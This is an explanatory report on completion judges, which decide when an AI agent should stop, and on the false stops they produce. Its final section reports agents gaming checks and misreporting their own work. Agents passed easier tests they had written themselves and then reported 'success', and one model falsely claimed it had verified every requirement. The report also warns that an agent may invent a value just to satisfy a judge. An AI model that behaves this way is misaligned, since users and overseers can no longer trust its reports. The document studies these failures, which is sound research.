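Testing a judge requires tool results known to be insufficient. A common shortcut is to label a search's results insufficient if they include none of the *gold* documents, which are those a dataset marks as containing the answer.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, showed that judging a search result by whether it includes a gold document fails as search improves. They ran four search methods on 858 questions and had a model, phi-4, check whether each result without a gold document still contained the reference answer. The share that did was 28% for the weakest method and 72% for the strongest. For a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The dataset had marked that document as irrelevant, even though the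 gold document contained the same passage word for word.

To test whether phi-4 accepted documents too readily, Kochergin and Konovalov gave it documents from unrelated conversations, and it accepted only 4% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, which audited 250 results without seeing the original labels, found the same decline in the labels' accuracy. A small model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when it read the disputed results from three of the search methods, compared with 1% when it had no documents. The problem also appeared in MTRAG, a dataset with relevance labels from human annotators, but the share of mislabelled results rose less there, from 23% to about 40%.

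These errors can make a good judge score badly. For the strongest search method, phi-4 classified 72% of the results that the shortcut labels insufficient as sufficient. If those classifications are right, a tester using the shortcut would record a false positive rate of 72% for a perfect judge. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend labelling each result by what it contains. For the flight request, this means accepting a bag fee that appears in the flight listing, even if the tester expected the agent to get it from the fee service.

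## What does a yes-or-no verdict leave out?

Many completion judges answer with a single word. In a typical example, *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) checks search results by giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a question and the documents a search returned. The prompt tells the model to reply "Yes" or "No", without explanation, depending on whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. The program cuts the reply off after one token.

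### The case for two answers

When the agent is about to stop, the program must either end the run or continue it. A one-word verdict is enough to decide which, takes little compute to produce and is easy for the program to parse.

Labels for training a binary judge are also easy to collect. *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SIM-RAG, a search system whose judge returns only "Accept" or "Reject". To generate the judge's training data, the system practised on questions with known answers. After each search, it proposed an answer, and a program labelled the attempt "Accept" if the answer matched the known one and "Reject" if it didn't. The system then searched again, up to a fixed number of rounds. With four rounds, 1,000 questions give 4,000 labelled examples, and nobody has to read any of them. However, the program also labels a lucky guess "Accept", even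 if the evidence behind it is insufficient.

A tester can easily count the errors of a binary judge, too. Von Däniken and colleagues tested their judge on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia articles. They counted a search as successful only if it had returned both relevant passages. The judge's true positive rate was 77%, and its false positive rate was 17% to 19%, depending on the search method. With one method, only 15% of the searches had succeeded, so these rates imply a precision of about 45%. (Some of the "false" positives may have been right, because other passages can contain the same facts.)

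Much of the possible improvement would come from making the binary verdict more accurate. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a version of SIM-RAG gave the exact reference answer about 30% of the time. When Yang and colleagues replaced its judge with one that had access to the reference answer, the figure rose to 47%. No real judge has that access, so 47% is an upper limit, but the system reached it using only "Accept" and "Reject".

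### What one word hides

Suppose the flight agent has the three fares but no bag fees, and the judge returns "no". The verdict is right, but it doesn't identify the missing fees, so the agent might look them up or might search for more flights. In SIM-RAG, the working model has to write the next query from the question and the evidence it already has, without a hint from the judge about what is missing.

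The program also can't distinguish a close call from an obvious one, because a judge returns "yes" whether it is barely confident or nearly certain.

A "no" also leaves out whether more work can help. Chen and colleagues list four possible next steps for a system that has searched its documents: answer, search again, widen the search to the web, or abstain. A yes-or-no verdict can select the first, but it can't distinguish among the other three. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict is one way to tell the program to give up.

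Letting the agent decide when to stop is risky. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents with a search source that kept failing. When asked separately, the models called the source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet they kept searching. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering at that point would have succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Only enforcement by the surrounding program made every model stop in line with its judgments.

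Finally, one word hides partial progress. In 47% to 56% of the HotpotQA searches that von Däniken and colleagues ran, the system found one of the two relevant passages but not the other. A binary label counts these searches as failures, just like searches that found neither. The difference matters to the model that writes the answer. With one search method, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, got 24% of its answers right when it had neither passage, 49% when it had one and 68% when it had both. (These figures exclude questions it declined to answer.)

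### A third answer

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *MARA*, added a label for partial progress. Their system answers questions about documents that contain charts, tables and slides. It goes through a ranked list of documents a few at a time, and after each batch the model returns one of three labels:

- **Sufficient.** The model writes the answer.
- **Partially sufficient.** The model saves the useful content to a memory and moves on to the next batch.
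- **Insufficient.** The model moves on without saving anything.

If the documents run out, the model answers from its memory, or abstains if the memory is empty. In the flight example, the three fares would count as partially sufficient, so the system would save them and look for the bag fees. A page about the airline's history would be insufficient, and the system would drop it.

The third label, "partially sufficient", is useful here because it determines what the system keeps. In the plain agent loop, every tool output stays in the prompt, so the label would have the same effect as "no" unless the developer attached a different action to it.

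The boundary between the lower two labels is also vague. In MARA's prompt, "partially sufficient" means relevant content that lacks "critical details", and "insufficient" means content that lacks "key facts". Output that lists fares but omits bag fees fits both descriptions.

Wu and colleagues tested the controller as a whole by replacing it with a rule that always used the top three documents. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.2% on scanned documents and from 68.0% to 62.4% on infographics. They didn't compare three labels with two, so the gain may come from reading documents in batches and stopping early, which is also possible with a binary judge.

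A third answer can have other meanings, such as "can't tell" in verifiers that may abstain.

### A stated confidence

A judge can also output a probability, for example "20% likely that the fares are enough", which the program then compares with a threshold. A developer could require 95% before the agent reports a completed booking and accept 80% for a casual question. The OpenHands judge already outputs a score of this kind, but the program uses a separate true-or-false field to determine whether to end the run.

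The confidence percentages that models state are often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a judge did the same, a 90% confidence threshold would filter out almost nothing.

How much to trust a model's stated confidence may also depend on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents' confidence matched their accuracy better when they used tools such as code interpreters, which give definite feedback. A confidence threshold that works for test results could therefore be too low for search results. Both findings concern models rating their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about judges.

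### The probability of "yes"

Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can read the probability of "yes" directly, without asking the model for a number. If "yes" gets 0.55 and "no" gets 0.45, a judge that always writes the more likely word returns "yes". A program that requires a probability of at least 0.9 for "yes" before it stops the agent would continue the run.

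The right threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that the work is complete, *S* the cost of a false stop and *K* the cost of a false continue. If more work would fix an incomplete run, stopping is the cheaper choice on average when

(1 − *p*) × *S* < *p* × *K*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / (*S* + *K*).

In the flight example, a false stop costs the traveller $30, because flight A costs $134 with a bag and flight B costs $104. If an unnecessary lookup costs $0.30 in computing and waiting time, the threshold for stopping should be about 0.99.

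This calculation needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 99 in 100 cases scored at 0.99 are complete. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), which uses a threshold to choose worked examples for a prompt, analyses the effect of small errors in the scores. If no score is off by more than *ε*, accepting everything above a threshold *τ* guarantees only that the true probability is at least *τ* − *ε*. With a threshold of 0.99 and errors of up to 0.05, the guarantee drops to 0.94. A higher threshold raises the guarantee, but the system then rejects more usable candidates and may exhaust its budget.

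*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated for yes-or-no questions. But most deployed models don't reveal these probabilities, so a developer who uses a commercial model as the judge may not be able to use them.

### A signal from inside the model

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading, instead of its written verdict. They gave the model a text one tenth at a time. After each tenth, small classifiers used the activations of a few attention heads (parts of the model that combine information from different words) to estimate whether the text so far was sufficient. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the model stopped reading and answered.

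Xie and colleagues trained the classifiers on datasets that mark where the evidence for each answer lies. They labelled a portion sufficient if it included the last piece of evidence, and insufficient otherwise.

The classifiers were compared with a prompt that asked the same model for a yes-or-no answer. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the true positive rate.

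| Model | Yes-or-no prompt | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 83.1 | 91.1 |

About half the cases were sufficient, so a judge that always returned "yes" would score about 67. The smallest model's written verdicts scored lower than that, even though its activations contained a good signal. The gap between verdicts and activations was much smaller for the largest model.

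Better detection didn't always lead to better answers. On short texts, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 59.5% of questions correctly when it stopped according to its activations and 59.1% when it stopped according to the prompt. On long texts, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better when it stopped according to the prompt.

To use this method, a developer needs access to the model's internals and has to train new classifiers for each model. The test was also easier than an agent's task because every text contained the answer, so the model would always reach it by reading on. A flight agent may need a bag fee that no tool can provide.

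### A list of what is missing

None of these signals identifies the missing bag fees. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, kept a yes-or-no field and added a list of gaps. Their system answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its judge reads the question and the evidence gathered so far, then returns a field called `sufficient`, which is true or false, and a list of *gap items*. If `sufficient` is true, the list must be empty. Each gap item has four fields:

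- `category`: the kind of information missing, such as an attribute, a relation, or a *bridge entity* (a person or thing that links two facts)
- `target`: the person or thing the gap concerns
- `slot`: the missing property
- `description`: a short phrase that explains the gap

For the flight request, a gap item might be:

`{"category": "attribute", "target": "flight A", "slot": "checked-bag fee", "description": "The price of one checked bag on flight A"}`

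The program uses a fixed rule to turn the gap into the next query. It joins the target and the slot, here "flight A checked-bag fee", and appends them to the original question. If either field is empty, it uses the description instead, and if the description is unusable, it repeats the original question. By default it uses only the first gap item, so it might not ask about flight B's fee until a later round.

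A second model then picks useful sentences from the search results, prioritizing those that fill the gap. It can return only sentence numbers, so it can't invent evidence. The program adds the chosen sentences to the evidence and calls the judge again. After at most four searches, the model that picked the sentences writes the answer.

In one run, the task was to identify the person Fredric Rieders had testified against, who had killed up to 60 patients and was serving three life terms in Colorado. The judge's first gap had the target "Fredric Rieders" and the slot "testified_against". The search turned up Michael Swango. The next gap concerned Swango's sentence, and the judge returned true after a search confirmed it.

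A gap list doesn't show whether the missing information can be found. For another question, the model had to name a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The search never returned the right article, and later gaps were about a local fishing club instead. The judge returned false every time, but after the last search the program had the model answer anyway, and the model named the wrong district.

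### Training the judge on another model's labels

Li and colleagues first ran the system with an untrained judge, always for the maximum number of rounds, and saved the question and evidence from each round. GPT-4o mini then labelled each snapshot with a verdict and gap items, under instructions to use only the supplied evidence even if it could answer without it. Li and colleagues removed malformed labels and those that clearly conflicted with the dataset's list of relevant articles. This left 2,804 snapshots, about half of them labelled sufficient, which they used to train and validate a judge with 3 billion parameters.

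Unlike SIM-RAG's labels, these don't reward a lucky guess, but the small judge can learn GPT-4o mini's mistakes.

On HotpotQA, the trained judge wrongly answered "insufficient" more often than it wrongly answered "sufficient" (31.60% of its verdicts versus 6.44%). Li and colleagues call the 6.44% a false positive rate, but they also describe both figures as percentages of the whole test set. If so, the share of incomplete cases wrongly judged "sufficient" was higher than 6.44%.

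### How much does the list help?

S2G-RAG gave the exact reference answer to 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG. Both systems used Llama 3 8B to write the answers and the same keyword-search method. The SIM-RAG figure is identical to the one SIM-RAG's creators published, so Li and colleagues apparently copied it instead of rerunning the system.

The gain of 10.6 points can't all be credited to the gap list, because S2G-RAG also selects evidence differently and trains its judge differently. Li and colleagues changed one part of their system at a time:

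| Version of S2G-RAG | Exact match on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
| Query from a free-text description of the gap | 41.5% |
| Whole documents instead of selected sentences | 39.5% |
| Untrained judge with the same output format | 39.2% |
| No judge | 27.5% |

Selecting sentences added 3.8 points and training the judge added 4.1. Building the query from separate fields instead of a free-text description added only 1.8, so a judge that describes in an ordinary sentence what is missing, as OpenHands' judge does, may provide most of the benefit.

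Removing the judge lowered performance by 15.8 points, but this removed both the stopping decision and the gap list. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the trained yes-or-no field and dropped only the list, so their results don't show how much the list adds. They also tested only document search. A flight agent would have to turn "flight A checked-bag fee" into a valid call to the fee service, which is harder than adding those four words to a search query.

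## How do repeated checks produce false stops?

When a program calls a completion judge several times during a run, the first yes ends the run. The judge can correct a wrong no at the next check, but it can't correct a wrong yes because the run has already ended. Because long runs include many checks, a judge that is usually right about a single record can still end a large share of them too early.

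### How small error rates add up

Suppose a program calls the judge after every tool output, and the agent passes through *k* states in which it doesn't yet have enough information. The judge's false positive rate, *a*, is the chance that it returns yes in one of these states. If its errors are independent, it correctly returns no in all *k* states with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The chance of a false stop is therefore

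1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

With a false positive rate of 10% and five insufficient states, this comes to 41%.

| False positive rate per check | 1 insufficient state | 3 states | 5 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

The formula doesn't include the true positive rate, so a judge that always recognizes finished work could still stop 41% of these runs before the work is finished. To keep false stops below 5% of runs, a developer needs a judge with a false positive rate of about 1% if there are five insufficient states, and about 0.5% if there are ten.

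Checking less often also reduces false stops. Claude Code and OpenHands call the judge only when the agent would otherwise stop, so if an agent makes 40 lookups before it replies, the judge runs once instead of 40 times. But the judge then can't stop an agent that had enough information after the third lookup.

### When the errors are correlated

A judge's errors during a run are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive records share most of their text. If the judge misreads a fare as including a bag, it may well make the same mistake at the next check.

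Suppose a judge has a 10% chance (*a*) of wrongly accepting an insufficient state, and it checks five such states (*k*) in each run. If it errs either in every insufficient state of a run or in none, repeated checks add no risk, and the chance of a false stop stays at 10%. If no run contains more than one error, the chance is 50%. Any other pattern of errors gives a chance between these limits, *a* and *k* × *a*.

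Correlation can also concentrate the false stops on certain requests. Suppose the judge's false positive rate is 0% on half of all requests and 20% on the other half. The average is still 10%, and over five states 34% of runs stop early instead of 41%. But all of these runs come from the second half, where 67% of runs stop early.

The false positive rate may also rise during a run. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, warn that a checker can be reliable on isolated cases and still accumulate false acceptances when a system keeps searching for an output the checker will accept. Feedback can make this worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that sends a grader's objections back for another attempt, and notes that it "can converge on the grader rather than on the task". If the judge objects that a reply contains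 no bag fee, the agent can satisfy the judge by looking up the fee or by making one up.

Asking the judge again about an unchanged record is also risky, because its verdict may change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts on the same question only 86.6% of the time. A program that repeats the question until it gets a "yes" will turn some correct "no" verdicts into false stops.

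A majority vote is safer than a single check. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a run with five insufficient states has a 13% chance of a false stop instead of 41%. The improvement is smaller if the votes share mistakes, which using different models doesn't fully prevent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

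### Retrying until the judge returns yes

Some systems produce a new answer when the judge rejects one, as AnyTool does when it restarts its search. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, and the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 30%. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 38 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Its precision is 68%, since 38 of the 56 answers it accepts are right.

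Further attempts increase the number of accepted answers but leave the precision at 68%:

| Attempts allowed | Requests with an accepted answer | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| 3 | 91% | 62% | 29% |
| 5 | 98% | 67% | 32% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for loops that keep the first answer to pass a check. If the generator and the checker stay the same, more retries make the loop less likely to end without an accepted answer, but they don't make the accepted answers more reliable. The problem grows when each step of a task builds on the last accepted result. If 68% of accepted results are right at each of five steps, the chance that all five are right is 14%.

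Relying on the judge's own verdicts overstates how often the system succeeds. If a developer counts every accepted answer as a success, a system with five attempts scores 98%, although it answered only 67% of requests correctly. Running the judge again on the accepted answers doesn't correct the overestimate. If the judge repeats its verdicts, every accepted answer passes again. Even if it makes independent errors at the same rates, it passes 74% of the accepted answers, although only 68% are right.

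Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same ceiling in programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's basic tests, then ran the accepted programs through a more thorough set. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the second set more often. For some of these models, even unlimited retries couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers point out that they would have missed the gap if they had used the basic tests both to accept programs and to score them.

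In their experiment, precision also fell as the number of attempts rose. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly at hard tasks, where the first program to pass was more likely to be wrong. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that half the requests in the retry example are easy, with 75% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5% right, so the average success rate is still 40%. The judge's precision on first attempts remains 68%, but with unlimited retries it falls to 52%.

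Stroebl and colleagues also tested how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free. If the harm is great enough, it is best to make no attempts.

The error rates in the retry example are realistic for some judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such checks, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If this means the model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, its precision would be 62% when 40% of attempts are right.

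A stricter judge can do better in a retry loop, even if it rejects much more good work. The same review describes a model with a false positive rate of only 2.0% that rejected 39.2% of correct responses. With this judge, precision in the retry example would be 95%. After up to five attempts, 73% of requests would have a right answer, compared with 67% for the more lenient judge, and only 4% would have a wrong one. The other 23% would have no accepted answer. (The 2.0% comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than an agent's natural mistakes.)

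### A stopping judge for Search-R1

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, August 2026) tested how a judge's errors affect a complete search process. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search returns. The study used Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained through reinforcement learning to decide when to search Wikipedia. It could make at most four searches per question. Luo left the agent unchanged and added a judge that could end the process early. If the judge's score crossed a threshold, the system answered from the documents it had found so far. Otherwise, Search-R1 continued as usual.

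Luo first measured how many searches a perfect stopping rule could save. Search-R1 made 523 searches on 200 HotpotQA questions. Before each search, Luo used a separate step to generate an answer from the documents already found, without affecting the run. This answer was correct before 143 of the searches (27.3%).

These searches came from 70 questions. In 60 of them, Search-R1 still ended with the right answer, so the extra searches only added time and computation. In the other 10, it ended with a wrong answer. A rule that stopped at the first correct answer would have raised the share of exact matches with the reference answer from 46.5% to 51.5%. No real judge can follow this rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

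**Training on yes-or-no labels.** In another exploratory test, Luo trained a judge on binary labels. This improved its ranking of states, meaning that it more often gave higher scores to states where stopping was right. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 0.732 to 0.828. But when the judge controlled the run, exact matches fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.635 to 1.430. (The starting point was lower than the 46.5% in the first test, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.)

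Better ranking made the system worse because the judge stopped too readily at the threshold Luo used. Average precision counts every state, including those the agent never reaches once the judge stops it. A higher threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

Luo then trained the judge to also list missing information, as in S2G-RAG. Wrong decisions to stop fell from 99 to 24, and those that Luo classified as premature fell from 18 to 4. Exact matches recovered to 35.5%, with an average of 2.390 searches. This exact-match rate was only 1.5 points higher than that of an untrained judge with the same output format (95% confidence interval: −1.0 to 4.0 points). The gap list seems to have made the trained judge more cautious, but this test doesn't establish that it improved the answers.

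**The main test.** For the final version, Luo trained a judge with 2 billion parameters on 3,009 states from 900 questions. A further 100 questions served to set the threshold, which had to give a precision of at least 90%. Luo then fixed the judge and the threshold and tested them on 800 new questions:

| | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 44.875% | 44.25% |
| Total searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |

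The judge saved 77 searches, or 3.7%, and lowered accuracy by 0.625 percentage points, within the two-point loss Luo had decided in advance to accept. But Luo didn't count the computation the judge used, so total computation may not have fallen.

The judge stopped 69 runs early, and 27 of these stops (39%) were unsafe by Luo's definition. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.625 points, with six answers changing from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The loss was small partly because Search-R1 would have answered many of the questions wrongly anyway, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often the judge's early stops were unsafe.

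The judge's precision fell from 0.91 on the 100 questions used to set the threshold to 0.62 in the main test. The 0.91 came from only 11 decisions to stop, 10 of them right, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.98. Luo had also selected the threshold because it did well on those same cases. If the threshold had been raised until precision reached 0.90 on the test questions, the judge would have recognized fewer than 1% of the opportunities to stop.

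### A "safe" stop can rest on a guess

Luo counts an early stop as safe if the answering step gives the correct answer at that point and Search-R1 would otherwise have searched again. This definition doesn't require the evidence to support the answer. With no searches, and therefore no documents, the answering step was right on 18.5% of the 200 exploratory questions. Those answers came from the model's training or from guesses.

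Under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, a judge should return "no" in such cases. The 27.3% therefore differs from the share of searches made after the agent had enough evidence, because it includes lucky guesses as opportunities to stop and excludes cases where the evidence was sufficient but the model misread it. A judge that strictly required sufficient evidence would correctly reject some of Luo's "safe" stops.

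### The cost of searching too long

A developer could avoid most false stops by making the judge very hard to satisfy, but this could also make the agent do unnecessary work. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models search when they control their own searches. The researchers built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.

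For each correct response, they removed searches from the end of the run one at a time to find the fewest that still gave a correct result. Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5% but only about one extra search for every four questions. Like Luo, they counted a correct response as enough, whether or not the evidence supported it.

Letting a model search more can use many more tokens without improving its accuracy. Xie and colleagues varied the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, rose from 57.4% with no searches to 60.9% with up to three, then fell slightly to 60.1% with up to 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the tokens used per correct response, from about 4,700 to 9,100.

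More searching can also make answers worse. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7%, down from 54.7%). A judge that keeps returning no when the information doesn't exist may therefore push the agent to invent an answer.

Telling models that they may decline to answer helped in this study. Averaged over six models, correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. But the effect may not generalize. When *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested a similar permission on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the model stopped earlier whether or not its evidence was good.

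Other agents stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. This is consistent with the finding that models search too much, because a model can know an answer before it has evidence for it. An agent can also search too much on one question and too little on the next, so a fixed number of searches won't solve both problems.

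### Weighing the two errors

How cautious the judge should be depends on how much harm each error does. By the earlier rule, the program should stop when *p*, the probability that the work is complete, exceeds *S* / (*S* + *K*), where *S* is the harm from a false stop and *K* the harm from a false continue. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a false stop is nine times as harmful, it is 0.9. Xie and colleagues argue that no single limit on searching suits every use, since a casual conversation needs a quick answer while legal research needs exhaustive coverage.

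The formula assumes that more work would fix an incomplete run and leave a complete one intact. Neither is guaranteed. Suppose another round costs *c*, fixes incomplete work with probability *f* and spoils complete work with probability *d*. Stopping now is cheaper than working for exactly one more round if

*p* > (*f* − *c* / *S*) / (*f* + *d*).

In the flight example, a false stop costs $30 and a lookup costs $0.30. The threshold of 0.99 holds only if the lookup always finds the fee and never makes the agent replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the lookup finds the fee half the time and has a 10% chance of causing that mistake, the threshold falls to 0.82. If it finds the fee only 1% of the time, the threshold is zero or below, so the agent should stop looking and tell the traveller that the fee is unavailable.

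*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for loops in which one model checks an answer and another tries to repair it. Ignoring the cost of a round, the threshold is *f* / (*f* + *d*). In the paper's experiments, it ranged from 0.954, in a setting where repairs usually helped, to 0.289, in a stress test where the repair prompt didn't suit the task. If an answer has a 60% probability of being correct, the program should continue in the first setting and stop in the second.

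Repeated repairs can severely reduce accuracy. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, 70.0% of the first answers were right, but only 11.6% were right after five compulsory rounds of repair. Using the estimated gain from another round to decide when to stop gave 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no repairs. In the favorable setting, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. The stress test used a small model and a deliberately unsuitable prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how often repairs cause this much damage.

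### Setting a threshold for the whole run

Even a threshold that gives each kind of error the right weight can produce too many false stops if the developer tests it only on single checks. The program stops at the first score above the threshold, so each additional check is another chance for an unusually high score to end the run too early. If 5% of insufficient records score above the threshold, five independent checks produce a false stop in 23% of runs.

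One solution is to set the threshold using the highest score in each run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for an alarm that warns when an agent is likely to fail. It records the highest alarm score in each past successful run, then sets the threshold so that few of these runs would have triggered the alarm.

For a completion judge, the roles are reversed. A developer would record the highest "complete" score the judge gave each past run while the work was still incomplete, then set the threshold above nearly all of these scores. By the formula Sadhuka and colleagues use, limiting false stops to 5% of runs with 95% confidence takes at least 59 labelled runs. With exactly 59, the threshold has to be the highest score in the set, so the judge may rarely return yes. More runs allow a lower threshold.

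Another solution is to divide an error budget among the checks. If a developer allows false stops in 5% of runs and expects five checks, each check gets a false positive rate of 1%. The total can't exceed 5%, no matter how the errors are correlated, but the judge may become stricter than necessary. Hegazy and colleagues start from a similar budget and use labelled past runs to relax it. In a simulation with a 10% limit, their method had an error rate of 8.2%, while the version without this adjustment stayed far below the limit.

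Both methods depend on past runs resembling the new ones. A threshold set on short flight searches may fail on trips with four connections, where the agent produces more incomplete results before it finishes the task. Changing the agent's model can also invalidate the threshold, even if the judge stays the same, because the new model may write incomplete answers that look more finished.

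## Why is unfinished work declared complete, and why do judges accept it?

When a program calls the completion judge only as the agent is about to stop, the record the judge reads often ends with the agent's claim that the task is done. The number of false stops therefore depends on how often such claims are wrong and how much the judge relies on them.

### Agents stop after passing an easier test

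*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could get published research software running. For each of 51 tasks, the agent received a paper, its code and a new Linux machine, and had to install everything the code needed. When the agent stopped, a hidden program ran a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as one round of training, and checked the output. Five models attempted every task, and 181 of the 255 runs failed.

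The agent ran out of time or steps in 79 of the failures and ended the run itself in the other 102. Agents had to leave a report with a status, which was "success" in 60 of these 102 runs and "partial" in another 32.

| Model | Failed runs (of 51) | Ended by the agent | Of those, reported as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 15 | 15 |
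| Grok 4.20 | 45 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47 | 42 | 17 |

The three models that passed the most tasks were less likely to end a failed run themselves, but whenever they did, they reported success. The two weakest models often reported that the work was only partly done. A better agent may therefore give a judge fewer unfinished runs, but with more misleading reports.

Overall, the success reports were wrong slightly more often than they were right. Agents ended 161 runs themselves, and 59 of those passed. One of the 59 had the status "partial", so at most 58 success reports were right, while 60 were wrong.

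In 86 of the 102 runs, the agent tested its work before stopping by running a real script, program or training command from the research code. In the other 16, it made only a superficial check, such as importing a package or displaying a help page. The more serious tests were still inadequate, because they were easier than the hidden test or tested the wrong thing.

One task concerned AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training few parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a small test around a toy model and reported success after the test passed. The hidden program then ran the paper's own training script, which crashed because it required a missing package that the toy model didn't need.

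The instructions probably contributed to agents declaring unfinished work complete. Wang and colleagues told the agents to run "a simple smoke test", meaning a quick check that the software works, and not to run the paper's full experiments. An agent that took this literally could stop after a toy example. The 102 runs therefore reflect both poor judgment by the agents and a vague standard for what counted as finished.

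### The agent writes its own standard

Agents also stopped too early even when their instructions asked for a thorough check. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compared several *harnesses*, the programs that surround a model and give it tools. The instructions in one harness, openJiuwen, require the model to re-check every stated requirement before it finishes. In this harness, Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, failed 45 of 63 difficult command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark.

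Ten of the failed runs ended without a final report. The other 35 ended with one, and in all 35 the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. Even if all 18 successful runs ended with the same statement, the statement would have been true in only 18 of 53 cases, or 34%.

In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but blamed another cause, such as a fault in its own test. In all three, the work later failed the benchmark's test on that point.

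A careful check can still go wrong, as it did when Kimi K3 had to design a game console chip whose video output matched a reference image pixel for pixel. The agent didn't have the reference image, so it wrote its own simulation of the console and compared the chip's output with that. Real repairs removed most of the mismatch. The agent then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of the simulation, found no difference, and took this as proof of a perfect match. After openJiuwen's reminder to re-check, the agent spent seven more turns testing against the same simulation. The benchmark found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

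With DeepSeek's harness, the same model repaired the remaining defect and passed. But the reminder in openJiuwen didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs Li and colleagues examined. They argue that a reminder is unlikely to help if the model keeps consulting the same evidence.

This is a problem for completion judges too, because a judge reading the console transcript would see many tests and a perfect final result. To correctly answer "no", it would have to notice that the last comparison used two different frames. A "no" that didn't mention the mismatched frames would do little more than openJiuwen's reminder did.

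### Complaints from real users

Benchmarks don't show how often false reports affect people. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 20,574 real coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The team used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. A second pass with the same model discarded episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

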